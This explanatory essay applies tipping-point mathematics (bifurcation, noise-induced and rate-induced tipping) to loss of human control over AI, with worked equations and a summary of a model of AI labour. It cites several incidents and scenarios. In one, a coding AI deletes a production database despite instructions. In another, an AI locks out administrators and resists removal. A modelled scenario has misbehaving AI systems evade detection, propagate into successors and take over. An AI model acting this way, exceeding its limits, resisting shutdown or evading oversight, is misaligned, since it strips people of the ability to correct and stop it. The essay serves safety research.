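# Bifurcation, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping as routes to loss of control over AI

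## What it means for control over AI to tip

A tipping point is a condition at which a small further change in a system's surroundings produces a large change in the system, usually abrupt and often hard to undo. Ecologists study tipping in lakes and forests, and climate scientists study it in ice cover and ocean currents. Human control over artificial intelligence might also tip. People might be able to direct, correct and stop AI systems for years while the systems improve, and then lose that ability within a short time.

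Mathematicians distinguish three ways a dynamical system (anything whose condition changes over time by some rule) can tip. Slow change can remove the system's stable condition. A shock can push the system out of a stable condition that still exists. Or the surroundings can change too fast for the system to follow, even if it would have coped with the same change if it had been slower.

### Loss of control and its grades

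Writers on AI policy disagree about what counts as loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that the two definitions classify some past incidents differently. For example, one AI coding system deleted an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. This was a loss of control on a broad reading of the Code, but not under the Report's definition, because people regained control easily.

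A workable compromise is to keep the Code's broad wording but grade loss of control by how hard it is to reverse. Loss of control then means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also includes reversal in its definition, which depends on whether a human operator can still prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes.

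The grades in current use come from Stix and colleagues. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples include the deleted database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and has the highest possible severity. Its main case is human extinction.

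Stix and colleagues based these grades on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. They could estimate an economic cost for only 12. Eight of these fell in the bounded range and four, all of them human extinction, in the strict range. The lower boundary of the bounded range, about $1.4 billion, is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of which events count as national-level. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it, which is one reason Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper. This is weak evidence, since people rarely write up scenarios about small accidents. Deviations still matter for tipping, because they are the disturbances from which a working system recovers.

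The grades are also a weak guide to reversibility. The paper rates each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but it uses one estimate of economic cost for both. Its graph therefore cannot separate an expensive disaster that people repair in a month from a cheaper one that they never repair. The paper also leaves out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, although a slow loss of control might lead to it.

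*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) adopts the three grades and adds time as a second dimension. Early AI safety writing mostly treated loss of control as a single event, with a sufficiently capable system either staying under human control or not. Later work allows for a loss that accumulates through drift and dependency. Such a loss can still involve tipping. Oversight may decline for years in reversible steps, then pass a point after which the steps can no longer be reversed.

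### A ball in a landscape

To ask whether control could tip, one has to say what changes and what pushes on it. The *state* of a system is the quantity that describes how it stands now; for control over AI, take how well human oversight holds. The *forcing* is the outside condition that changes and pushes on the state, here mainly AI capability and how widely people use it. With $x$ for the state and $\lambda$ for the forcing, the general form is

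$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, \lambda(t)),$$

which means only that the speed at which oversight improves or decays depends on how good it already is and on how capable and widespread AI is at that moment.

Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, picture a system that can tip as a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position is the system's state, and the bottom of a valley is a *stable equilibrium*, to which the ball returns after a small nudge. The *basin of attraction* is the set of all positions from which the ball rolls back to the same valley floor, and the hilltop at its edge is the *basin boundary*. A ball that gets past the hilltop rolls away to some other state. For oversight, one valley might represent a world in which competent people check AI systems and act on what they find, and the next valley a world in which checking has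 become a formality.

The forcing determines the shape and position of this landscape. Suppose first that a rising forcing flattens it. The valley gets shallower until its floor meets the hilltop and both vanish. A *bifurcation* is a change in which an equilibrium disappears or loses its stability, and this kind is called a *fold*. The forcing at which it happens is the *critical level*. Once the forcing rises past that level and stays there, the ball rolls away, however slowly the forcing rose.

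Even if the valley keeps its shape, a hard enough jolt or an unlucky run of small ones can carry the ball over the hilltop.

In the least intuitive case, the landscape moves sideways so far that the ball's old resting place ends up beyond the new hilltop. The outcome depends on how fast the landscape moves. If it moves slowly, the ball stays close to the moving valley floor, which mathematicians call *tracking* the equilibrium. If it moves fast, the hilltop passes beneath the ball before the ball can roll far enough to stay in the valley, even though the valley is as deep as ever. The *critical rate* is the speed that separates the two outcomes.

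After a fold, restoring the old forcing restores the old valley but does not put the ball back in it. This is called *hysteresis*. A deviation is roughly a ball that rolls back without much help. Bounded loss of control is a ball in the next valley that people can still push back over the hill with great effort, and strict loss of control is a ball in a valley with no way out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives an organisational condition for recovery: every relevant level must have systems that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild.

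The tipping model is an aid to thinking about oversight, which has many dimensions and may have only one stable state. With only one stable state, control over AI could decline smoothly and never tip.

### The classification of 2012

The three types come from *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2012), which defines them using a "quasi-static attractor". In the simplest case, this is the stable equilibrium the system would have if the forcing stopped changing now. In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, a bifurcation of that attractor causes an abrupt or qualitative change. In *noise-induced tipping*, random fluctuations push the system out of the attractor's neighbourhood. In *rate-induced tipping*, which the paper calls rate-dependent, the system fails to track the attractor as it moves.

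Climate scientists already knew two of these mechanisms. Klaus Hasselmann had proposed in 1976 that fast-changing weather acts as random forcing on slower parts of the climate, such as ocean and ice, and Alfonso Sutera had calculated that noise could flip a simple climate model between a warm and a cold state roughly every 100,000 years. Timothy Lenton and others had described climate tipping as a slowly varying input passing through a bifurcation. Earlier work had identified rate-dependent tipping, but according to Ashwin and colleagues nobody had discussed it in detail, and most of their paper is about it.

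Each of the three mechanisms can cause tipping on its own in one simple climate model, run with different settings for each. The model balances the sunlight a planet absorbs against the heat it radiates. It has a stable warm state and, at a lower temperature, an unstable one that serves as the basin boundary. When incoming sunlight fell steadily by 0.04 per cent of its starting value a year, the two states met at a fold and the temperature collapsed. When sunlight stayed constant, random fluctuations acting on the temperature were enough to carry it across the boundary. For the rate-dependent case, the relationship between the planet's reflectivity and its temperature was changed so that the two states shifted but could never meet. With the rate parameter at 0.18 per year, the planet departed temporarily from its warm state and then returned. At 0.19 it tipped, although the two runs had the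 same start and end conditions and differed only in speed.

Some cases of rate-induced tipping can be recast as bifurcations. If the equilibrium moves at constant speed, using coordinates that move with it can turn the problem into an ordinary fold, with the speed as the forcing. Ashwin and colleagues acknowledge this for some of their examples but still keep the types separate, because at the critical rate the system loses the ability to track the equilibrium, while the equilibrium itself still exists. The distinction matters in practice because stopping the change early enough lets the system settle back if speed alone is the problem, but not if the system has passed a fold, since the equilibrium is then gone.

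*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) still sorts tipping into bifurcation, noise-induced and rate-induced types, but this classification may not be complete. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) counts the bifurcation type as one of many mechanisms, and Ashwin and colleagues themselves expected realistic systems to combine the types.

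### Three scenarios for AI

Take an imaginary public agency whose inspectors check AI systems and can order their withdrawal.

In a bifurcation-induced scenario, the inspectors leave more of the checking to AI systems as the systems improve, so they get less practice and lose skill, which makes delegating look even more sensible. Up to some level of AI capability, training makes up for the loss. Beyond that level, a competent workforce can no longer sustain itself, and the agency ends up approving what it cannot assess. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this kind of loop between human skill and delegation, with a critical AI capability and two stable states. Some evidence supports the first step. Bollinger and colleagues report that as AI agents prove useful, operators review their outputs less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to give away.

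Now suppose the agency is working well and one severe incident overwhelms it. An AI system locks administrators out of several essential networks at once. The emergency occupies every expert the agency has, and officials keep services running by giving other AI systems powers that nobody later takes back. The agency would have recovered from a smaller incident. This is noise-induced tipping, although mathematical models of it more often use a stream of small random disturbances than a single large one.

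In the rate-induced scenario, the agency loses control because AI capability rises faster than it can adapt, even without lost skills or a disaster. Suppose the agency takes four years to retrain its staff and rewrite its rules for a new generation of AI. It can keep up with a given rise in capability spread over twenty years. If the same rise takes three years, inspectors examine new systems with methods made for old ones, unsolved problems pile up, and the agency falls so far behind that it cannot recover even after the growth stops. With more time to adapt, it could have overseen AI at every level of capability reached.

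Writers on AI often make these three claims without the mathematics. *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, by Gardels, describes an interview in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the decisive moment comes when the time left until loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) attributes the danger to compressed timescales, which remove the margin of error that let flawed institutions survive. Both are claims about rates. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap between AI capability and the capacity to control it, which widens whenever capability grows faster. They call the gap conceptual shorthand and warn that a widening gap does not by itself establish inadequate control. They are right, because without an equilibrium and a basin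 boundary there is no critical rate to compare the growth with.

Verbal claims can also leave the type of tipping unclear. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an accumulative loss of control in which vulnerabilities build up until they reach a trigger point. This could be a fold, or it could equally be a valley that has become so shallow that a once-harmless shock pushes the system out of it. The "state of vulnerability" described by Stix and colleagues is closer to the second case, because AI systems in that state have enough access and capability to cause loss of control once a malfunction triggers it.

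Nobody seems to have applied all three types to control over AI. Searches of research preprints and the web in December 2026 turned up no such work, though a forum post or news article may have escaped them. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) names all three types but uses AI to predict tipping in other systems. The nearest relatives cover one or two:

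- Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, model an oversight "gate" that fails at a fold, with hysteresis.
- Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds a fold in how people come to rely on AI. A faster rise in AI's benefits only delays the jump in this model, so it is not a case of rate-induced tipping.
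- *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) has two routes to the collapse of human capacity. AI use can pass a critical level at which the good state vanishes, or capacity can fall below a minimum while the good state still exists.

So the rate-induced type, the one behind Russell's warning, is also the one for which a worked-out AI model is hardest to find.

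### Why the type matters

The three routes differ in their safety margins, warning signs and remedies. For a threshold, the margin is the distance between the present forcing and the critical level, and a system that recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances may be nearing that level. For a shock, the margin is the distance between the state and the basin boundary, relative to the size of the shocks that might occur, and there may be no warning. For a rate, the margin is the difference between the actual speed of change and the critical speed. A cap on AI capability could keep the agency in the first scenario below its threshold, but it would do little to prevent an incident that today's systems can already cause. The agency in the third scenario needs more time or a faster way to retrain.

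Mistaking one route for another can therefore lead to missed warnings or to a remedy that itself causes tipping. Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect warning methods built for bifurcations to work for noise-induced or rate-induced tipping, since neither requires the equilibrium to lose stability. In one of the models that Ritchie and colleagues analyse, reversing the forcing keeps the system from crossing a fold, but reversing it too quickly makes the system tip on the way back.

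## Describing a scenario so that it can be tested

Most loss-of-control scenarios describe a series of events, which can usually fit any of the three types of tipping until someone specifies the variables. This means deciding what the state is, what the forcing is, what restores control after a disturbance, where the boundary lies, and what units to measure time in. Each decision can rule out a type of tipping before anyone looks at evidence.

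### The state and the forcing

The state has to be a quantity that can rise and fall, and "human control" is too vague to be one. For the agency of inspectors, the state could be the number of trained staff, the share of dangerous systems they catch, or the most capable AI system they can still assess properly. The last of these is convenient because it is on the same scale as AI capability, so one can define a gap between the two. But Sienicki and Sienicki, who define such a gap for society as a whole, concede that neither side of it has an agreed measure. Subtracting one from the other makes sense only once a particular assessment has defined both in the same units. For instance, an assessment could compare the longest software task that AI systems finish reliably with the longest one whose result inspectors can check.

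The number of state variables also matters. In *Rate-Induced Tipping*, Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021) distinguish an irreversible form of rate-induced tipping, where the system moves to another stable state and stays there, from a reversible form, where it loses track of its equilibrium, makes a large excursion and comes back. The reversible form needs at least two state variables. Certain nerve cells behave this way. They adjust to a slow rise in voltage, even up to very high levels, but fire if the voltage rises fast enough. Describing oversight with a single number therefore rules out a scenario in which AI capability jumps to a new level, people lose control for a year, and control then returns by itself.

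The forcing has to come from outside the system. Ashwin and colleagues call a system open if inputs can change its course, and closed if its future depends only on its present state. AI capability is an outside input to the agency as long as the agency has little influence on it. If the agency can delay AI development, or if the scenario is about AI systems building their successors, capability is part of the system's state. A fully closed description has no forcing that could pass a critical level or exceed a critical rate, so the outcome depends only on where the system starts.

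A threshold scenario needs only a level of the forcing, such as the AI capability in *The enrichment paradox* beyond which human skill collapses. A rate scenario also needs how far the forcing moves, how fast, and where it stops. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2015), in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, note that mathematicians have no agreed rigorous definition of a tipping point, and propose one for forcings that move smoothly from one constant level to another. *Close tracking* means that the state stays within a chosen distance of the moving equilibrium throughout. *End-point tracking* requires only that the state finish at the equilibrium that belongs to the final level. Tipping is a failure of end-point tracking, so an agency that falls badly behind for five years and then catches up has had a crisis but has not tipped.

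### What restores control, and where that stops working

All three types of tipping start from a stable equilibrium, so a scenario must include a process that restores control when things go wrong. For example, if an inspector approves a dangerous system and the harm comes to light, managers might revise the test that missed it. Without such corrections, mistakes add up and there is no equilibrium to tip away from. Deviations, the small incidents that people contain easily, are probably the best evidence that such a process exists and of how quickly it works.

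According to Wieczorek and colleagues, an agency that recovers from mishaps faster than AI advances can still be vulnerable to rate-induced tipping. Its recovery has to be fast enough compared with the movement of the equilibrium, and a small change in the forcing can move the equilibrium a long way. For example, an agency might replace lost staff within six months and still be at risk if a modest gain in AI capability makes most of its inspection methods useless.

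The *boundary* is where the restoring process stops working. A scenario should explain what causes it, such as a backlog of cases so long that inspectors have no time to learn about new systems. How the boundary moves determines which types of tipping are possible. If it never moves, only shocks can cause tipping. If it meets the equilibrium as the forcing rises, there is also a critical level of forcing. If it passes the equilibrium's old position, there can be a critical rate of increase.

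Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek prove that a system with one state variable tracks its moving equilibrium at any speed if the basin of attraction always contains every earlier position of the equilibrium. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) calls the failure of this condition basin instability. In one dimension, basin instability is both necessary and sufficient for rate-induced tipping. With more variables, it is still sufficient but no longer necessary.

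The choice of time units makes little difference for thresholds, but it can change the conclusion about whether rate-induced tipping occurs, because a speed is only meaningful relative to a clock.

### A running example

Ashwin and colleagues give a pair of equations that is about as simple as a model of rate-induced tipping can be. Their variables stand for nothing in particular, so one can rename them for AI oversight. Let $c$ be AI capability, $h$ the capability that oversight can handle, and $g = c - h$ the gap between them, which is negative when oversight is ahead. Then

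$$\frac{dc}{dt} = r, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = s - g^2,$$

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = g^2 - s + r.$$

AI capability grows at a constant speed $r$. Oversight improves at speed $s - g^2$, where $g$ is the gap between the two, so it improves fastest, at its top adaptation speed $s$, when it is level with AI. When oversight is far ahead, its improvement slows, which one can read as complacency, since nobody funds better inspection of systems that inspectors already handle easily. When oversight is far behind, its improvement slows because inspectors learn little from systems they cannot understand. Once the gap exceeds $\sqrt{s}$, oversight gets worse in absolute terms. The equation treats being ahead and being behind symmetrically for convenience, and nobody has measured whether real institutions behave that way.

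The gap stops changing when $g^2 = s - r$. If $r$ is smaller than $s$, this has two solutions, a stable equilibrium at $g = -\sqrt{s-r}$ and a boundary at $g = +\sqrt{s-r}$. Oversight can fall behind AI and still recover if the gap stays below the boundary. For example, with $s = 1$ and $r = 0.75$, the equilibrium is at $-0.5$ and the boundary is at $+0.5$. At a gap of $0.4$, the right-hand side is $0.16 - 0.25 = -0.09$, so the gap closes and oversight pulls ahead again. At a gap of $0.6$, it is $0.36 - 0.25 = +0.11$, so the gap widens at an increasing speed.

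Faster growth brings the equilibrium and the boundary together:

| Growth speed $r$ (with $s = 1$) | Stable equilibrium | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.96 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0 (the two meet) | 0 |
| above 1 | none | none |

The critical rate is therefore $s$ if oversight starts level or ahead, and $s - g_0^2$ if it starts behind by a gap $g_0$ between zero and $\sqrt{s}$. With $s = 1$ and a starting gap of $0.5$, oversight fails at any growth speed above $0.75$, although it could have handled $0.9$ if it had started level.

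The equation for the gap does not include the level of capability $c$, so oversight in this example can handle any level of AI if growth is slow enough. Rising capability therefore cannot cause bifurcation-induced tipping here. It could if $s$ fell as capability rose, for example because inspectors lost practice as they delegated more. Even the slowest growth would then tip the system at the capability where $s$ reached zero. The example also allows tipping by shock, since any sudden setback larger than $2\sqrt{s-r}$ carries the system from its equilibrium past the boundary.

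The event at $r = s$ is rate-induced tipping if capability is treated as the forcing. If growth speed is treated as the forcing, the same event is an ordinary fold, because the gap is a coordinate that moves with the equilibrium.

The analysis so far applies to capability that grows forever. If capability instead rises by a fixed amount and then stops, the size of the rise matters as well as the speed. At a constant level of capability, the equilibrium lies at $h = c + \sqrt{s}$ and the boundary at $h = c - \sqrt{s}$, so they are $2\sqrt{s}$ apart. A rise smaller than $2\sqrt{s}$ never moves the boundary past the old equilibrium, so oversight recovers however fast the rise happens. A larger rise tips the system if it comes fast enough.

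The example is only an illustration. The values of $r$ and $s$ in the table are not based on data, and the units of capability and time are chosen so that $g^2$ needs no coefficient. The equation has no second resting state, and beyond the boundary the gap reaches infinity in a finite time, which is impossible in a real system. The equation can therefore show whether oversight escapes from its equilibrium, but it cannot distinguish a bounded loss of control from a strict one.

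### A model with more of the world in it

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a much fuller model of the labour that goes into building new AI systems, written mainly by David Johnston. People supply part of this labour and AI systems supply a growing part. AI labour is *uncooperative* if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to make successor systems behave the same way. Everything else is *cooperative*. The classification applies to each task separately, so a system that misbehaves in 5 per cent of its tasks supplies both kinds of labour.

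Uncooperative labour has two sources. In *leakage*, people or cooperative AI systems try to build a well-behaved successor but accidentally build some misbehaviour into it, through oversights or poor understanding. In *self-propagation*, uncooperative labour reproduces itself. Leakage runs only towards uncooperative labour, on the assumption that carelessness will rarely make a system more cooperative.

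Detection and repair work against both sources. Developers and cooperative AI systems document kinds of misbehaviour and later fix them. Meanwhile, uncooperative systems work to avoid detection, and AI development becomes harder to observe because there is more of it and it is more automated.

Write $q$ for the uncooperative share of AI labour, $n$ for human labour relative to AI labour, and $O$ for the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed. With some symbols changed, the core of the model is

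$$q' = \gamma\left(\frac{(1-O)\,G}{F} - q\right), \qquad G = k_c(1-q) + k_h n + k_u q,$$

where the prime means change per unit of the model's own clock. $G$ is the uncooperative labour that would arise without repairs: leakage from cooperative AI at rate $k_c$, leakage from people at rate $k_h$, and self-propagation at rate $k_u$. Repairs stop a fraction $O$ of it. $F = (1-q) + n + k_u q - \delta O G$ is all new labour, less the fraction $\delta$ of the intercepted work that developers throw away instead of redirecting. The share $q$ then moves toward the uncooperative share of new labour, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly new systems replace old ones.

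Three stocks determine $O$: problems that developers have documented but not fixed ($b$), problems they have fixed ($f$), and evasion ($e$). If people and AI are equally good at monitoring, as the central calibration assumes, the stocks follow

$$b' = \frac{m(1-q+n)}{F} - (1+\rho)\,b, \qquad f' = \rho b - f, \qquad e' = p + \frac{a\,m\,q}{F} - e, \qquad O = \frac{f}{b+f+e}.$$

Here $m$ is the productivity of monitoring, $\rho$ the speed at which developers fix documented problems, $p$ the difficulty that growth itself adds to observation, and $a$ the advantage of hiding over finding. All three stocks are measured relative to the amount of AI labour, so each stock shrinks as that labour grows unless someone keeps adding to the stock. Human labour dilutes in the same way, with $n' = -n$. The equations contain a feedback loop in which more uncooperative labour reduces monitoring and increases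 evasion. This lowers $O$ and lets more uncooperative labour through.

The numbers come from a mixture of published measurements and guesses:

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share at the start | 5% | observed misbehaviour of about 2.5%, with half of all misbehaviour assumed visible |
| Human labour relative to AI labour at the start | 5 | a guess that AI speeds developers up by about 20% |
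| Leakage, $k_c$ and $k_h$ | 0.062 | solved so that the model fits today's share; equal for people and AI by assumption |
| Self-propagation, $k_u$ | 1 | assumption that neither pool has an advantage |
| Fix rate, $\rho$ | 1.27 | five of Anthropic's safety reports, in which known misbehaviour halves in about four months |
| Evasion advantage, $a$ | 2 | judgement, with no strong reason against 10 |
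| Turnover, $\gamma$ | 1.75 | pace of major model releases |
| Discarded work, $\delta$ | 0.7 | rough rule of thumb |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | growth in revenue, computing power and algorithmic efficiency |

In a simulation started from these values, the uncooperative share settles near 25 per cent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. When seven of the uncertain quantities vary over wide ranges, 35 per cent of the simulations stay below that threshold in the long run.

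Failure in the model is usually smooth. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year, and nothing special happens at that point. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is ten times human labour, and reaches 20 per cent more than five years after AI labour overtakes human labour. Most failures in the varied simulations are faster. Of the simulations that end above 20 per cent, a quarter pass that level within about five months of AI labour overtaking human labour. The smoothness also depends on leakage and the other rates staying constant, because a sudden jump in leakage makes the model fail abruptly.

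The weakest step behind the 25 per cent figure is the treatment of self-propagation. The calibration counts all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself in successor systems. Hardly any does today, but the calibration counts it this way because self-propagation is expected to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends near 1.5 per cent. In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, Johnston calls the predictions "not at all robust" and puts little weight on them. The model is more useful for showing what follows from a set of assumptions than for prediction.

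The model has a threshold, and the companion post reports that raising self-propagation by only 3 to 4 per cent crosses it and leads to full takeover. With human labour diluted away and the parameters at their central values, the model has three equilibria, where every rate of change is zero. One near 25 per cent is stable, one near 93 per cent is unstable, and one at 100 per cent is stable. As self-propagation rises, the lower stable equilibrium moves up and the unstable one moves down until they meet near the halfway mark and vanish, leaving only the one at 100 per cent. This is a fold, and it produces hysteresis, because the system stays at 100 per cent even if self-propagation returns to its old value.

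In the model, a large enough shock could also carry the system past the unstable state. But EleutherAI warns that the model works poorly when the uncooperative share is high. The model leaves out open conflict between the pools and assumes that developers never shift resources from building AI to making it safe. A boundary near 93 per cent is well within that range, so its exact position means little.

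### A clock that hides speed

A faster calendar pace of AI progress cannot cause rate-induced tipping in this model, because the model measures time by growth in AI labour. Its time variable is $\sigma = \ln(A/A_0)$, where $A$ is total AI labour and $A_0$ is its starting value. One unit of $\sigma$ passes each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, which takes roughly seven months at the central doubling time.

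We ignore turnover and assume that uncooperative labour grows at $\Lambda A F_u$ and total AI labour at $\Lambda A F$, where $F_u = (1-O)G$ and $\Lambda$ is the overall pace of AI progress. The uncooperative share then changes at $\Lambda(F_u - qF)$ per unit of calendar time, while the clock advances at $\Lambda F$. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels $\Lambda$ and gives $F_u/F - q$. The pace of AI progress therefore affects when the system reaches each state, but not the sequence of states or where it ends.

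Using AI growth as the clock does not by itself remove speed from a model. In the running example, one can also measure time by capability, which gives

$$\frac{dg}{dc} = 1 - \frac{s - g^2}{r},$$

and the growth speed $r$ is still there, because oversight adapts in calendar time. Speed drops out of the larger model because every process in it, including monitoring and repair, accelerates along with automation. EleutherAI points out that a term tied to calendar time would not cancel. It also lists as a limitation that the replacement of old systems might stop keeping pace with automation if there are "human-pace" limits on it.

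The fix rate shows how much this could matter. Its value of 1.27 is the time AI labour takes to double, five months, divided by the time known misbehaviour takes to halve, roughly four months. Suppose the four months are the time people need to investigate, agree and retrain, and automation does not shorten them. If AI labour doubles every three months, the fast end of the range behind the central estimate, the fix rate falls to about 0.76. With the other central values unchanged, the resting point near 25 per cent disappears, though only narrowly, and the share climbs to full takeover. EleutherAI likewise finds takeover when the fix rate drops below its central value. One process that stays at human speed is enough to give the model a critical speed of AI progress.

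So the model provides no evidence that the pace of AI progress is harmless. It assumes that AI can speed up every part of oversight as much as it speeds up AI development, and whether pace matters depends on whether that assumption is true.

### When a decline is not tipping

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises from 5 to 25 per cent. This would be a serious deterioration but not tipping, because the equilibrium itself moves upward as human labour is diluted, and the system follows it without crossing a boundary. Bollinger and colleagues describe loss of control as a matter of degree rather than a threshold event, and they are right about paths like this one.

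One can test whether a scenario involves tipping by comparing two nearly identical histories. For example, two agencies might differ only in that one starts with a slightly longer backlog or faces slightly faster growth in AI capability. If such a small difference can send one agency back to good oversight and the other away from it, a boundary lies between them. If the scenario has no alternative state and no boundary, the two agencies end up in nearly the same condition whatever their histories. Oversight may still decline a great deal, and people may suffer for it, but there is no critical level or rate to estimate, and restoring the old conditions restores the old quality of oversight.

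A system can tip even without an alternative state. The running example has none and still tips. Ashwin and colleagues also construct a system with one fast and one slow variable, whose single equilibrium attracts it from every starting point as long as the forcing stays fixed. When the forcing drifts too quickly, the fast variable reaches a fold in the set of states it normally follows and breaks away, although there is no basin boundary. Peat soils may do something similar, releasing their carbon suddenly if the air warms too fast. For the agency, the fast variable could be the backlog of cases and the slow variable the skill of the staff. A scenario with two such variables needs a check for this kind of threshold before anyone classes it as a gradual decline.

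## Testing for a threshold crossed by slow change

A loss-of-control scenario takes the threshold route if slowing the change would only postpone the loss. Since speed doesn't affect whether the loss happens, an analyst can test for this route by holding conditions constant, finding the equilibria, changing the conditions slightly, and repeating until the stable equilibrium disappears or the plausible range of conditions has been covered.

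### How the stable state disappears

In the running example, where $dg/dt = g^2 - s + r$, let AI capability grow at a constant speed $r = 0.5$. The top adaptation speed $s$ falls slowly from 1 because inspectors delegate more of their checking and lose practice. The graph of $dg/dt$ against the gap $g$ is U-shaped and crosses zero twice, at the stable equilibrium $g = -\sqrt{s - 0.5}$ and at the boundary $g = +\sqrt{s - 0.5}$.

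Lowering $s$ lifts the whole curve. The curve crosses zero at −0.71 and +0.71 when $s = 1$, and at −0.32 and +0.32 when $s = 0.6$. At $s = 0.5$ the bottom of the curve just touches zero, so the equilibrium and the boundary merge and control disappears, even though oversight can still improve at half its original top speed. Below 0.5 the curve is above zero everywhere, so the gap widens from any starting point.

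Finding the equilibria of a model with more variables usually takes a computer. For each fixed value of the forcing, the modeller finds the states where every rate of change is zero and checks whether small disturbances to them die out. It helps to start simulations from several very different states, because an equilibrium far from the present one is easy to miss. Running the forcing back then shows whether the old state returns at the level where it vanished.

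As Hastings and colleagues point out, this procedure assumes infinitely slow change. Real change is faster, so the system lags behind it. Suppose $s$ falls by 0.001 per unit of time. When it passes 0.5, the gap is still about −0.07, so oversight is slightly ahead of AI and inspectors would see little wrong. The gap reaches zero about 10 units of time later and 0.71 after about 22 units, then takes only about one more unit to reach 3.

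Because of this lag, people can still restore control after $s$ crosses its critical level. Raising $s$ straight back to 1 works until the gap reaches 0.71, the boundary at $s = 1$. Hastings and colleagues note that quick action can save an ecosystem that has essentially tipped already, and *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) also allows for a system to overshoot its threshold without tipping. How far people can safely overshoot the critical level depends on how quickly they can reverse the change.

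Because of hysteresis, regaining control after a late response takes more effort than keeping it would have. At a gap of 3, the equation gives $dg/dt = 9 - s + 0.5$, which is negative only if $s$ exceeds 9.5, nineteen times the level at which control disappeared. Stopping AI growth altogether barely helps, since $s$ would still have to exceed 9. The effort need not be permanent, because the required $s$ falls as the gap closes, and below a gap of 0.71 the original value of 1 is enough again. In textbook cases of hysteresis, the system settles in a second stable state, and returning it requires a fixed level of forcing. This equation has no second stable state, so the required $s$ keeps rising as the gap grows, from 1.5 at a gap of 1 to 4.5 at a gap of 2.

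To turn this into a critical level of AI capability, we have to specify how $s$ depends on capability. If each unit of capability $c$ lowers $s$ by 0.01, then $s = 1 - 0.01c$ and the equilibrium vanishes at $c = 50$. Halving the growth speed to 0.25 moves that point to $c = 75$. In this version of the example, slower growth raises the critical level, but never above $c = 100$, where oversight can no longer improve at all.

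### Human skill and delegation

Few AI models are explicit enough for this test. One of them is *The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, which has two state variables: human skill $H$ and the share of tasks $D$ that people delegate to AI. Both run from 0 to 1. AI capability $K$ is the forcing, on the same scale as skill. The equations are

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D,$$

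$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D^2(1-D).$$

In the first equation, people learn at rate $\alpha$, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and people with more skill learn faster until they approach full mastery. They forget at rate $\beta$ in proportion to how much they delegate. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people and shrinks when people are better. The last term represents social pressure, which makes each person delegate more when others do.

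With $K$ fixed below 1, the model has two stable states. In one, people keep full skill and delegate nothing ($H=1$, $D=0$). In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything ($H=0$, $D=1$). An unstable equilibrium lies on the boundary between them and moves towards the skilled state as $K$ rises. With the paper's baseline rates, it is at 77 per cent skill and 27 per cent delegation when $K = 0.5$, and at 96 per cent skill and 6 per cent delegation when $K = 0.9$. At $K = 1$ it reaches the skilled state, which loses its stability.

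This event is a *transcritical* bifurcation, in which two equilibria meet and exchange stability rather than both vanishing, as they would in a fold. The practical result is much the same, because any delegation now leads to complete dependence. Skill does not decline as the threshold approaches. A fully skilled population stays fully skilled at both $K = 0.5$ and $K = 0.99$, but the size of the disturbance it can survive shrinks. This is why Park, Kim and Han find a collapse at a lower capability, around 0.85, when they add random disturbances in a simulation.

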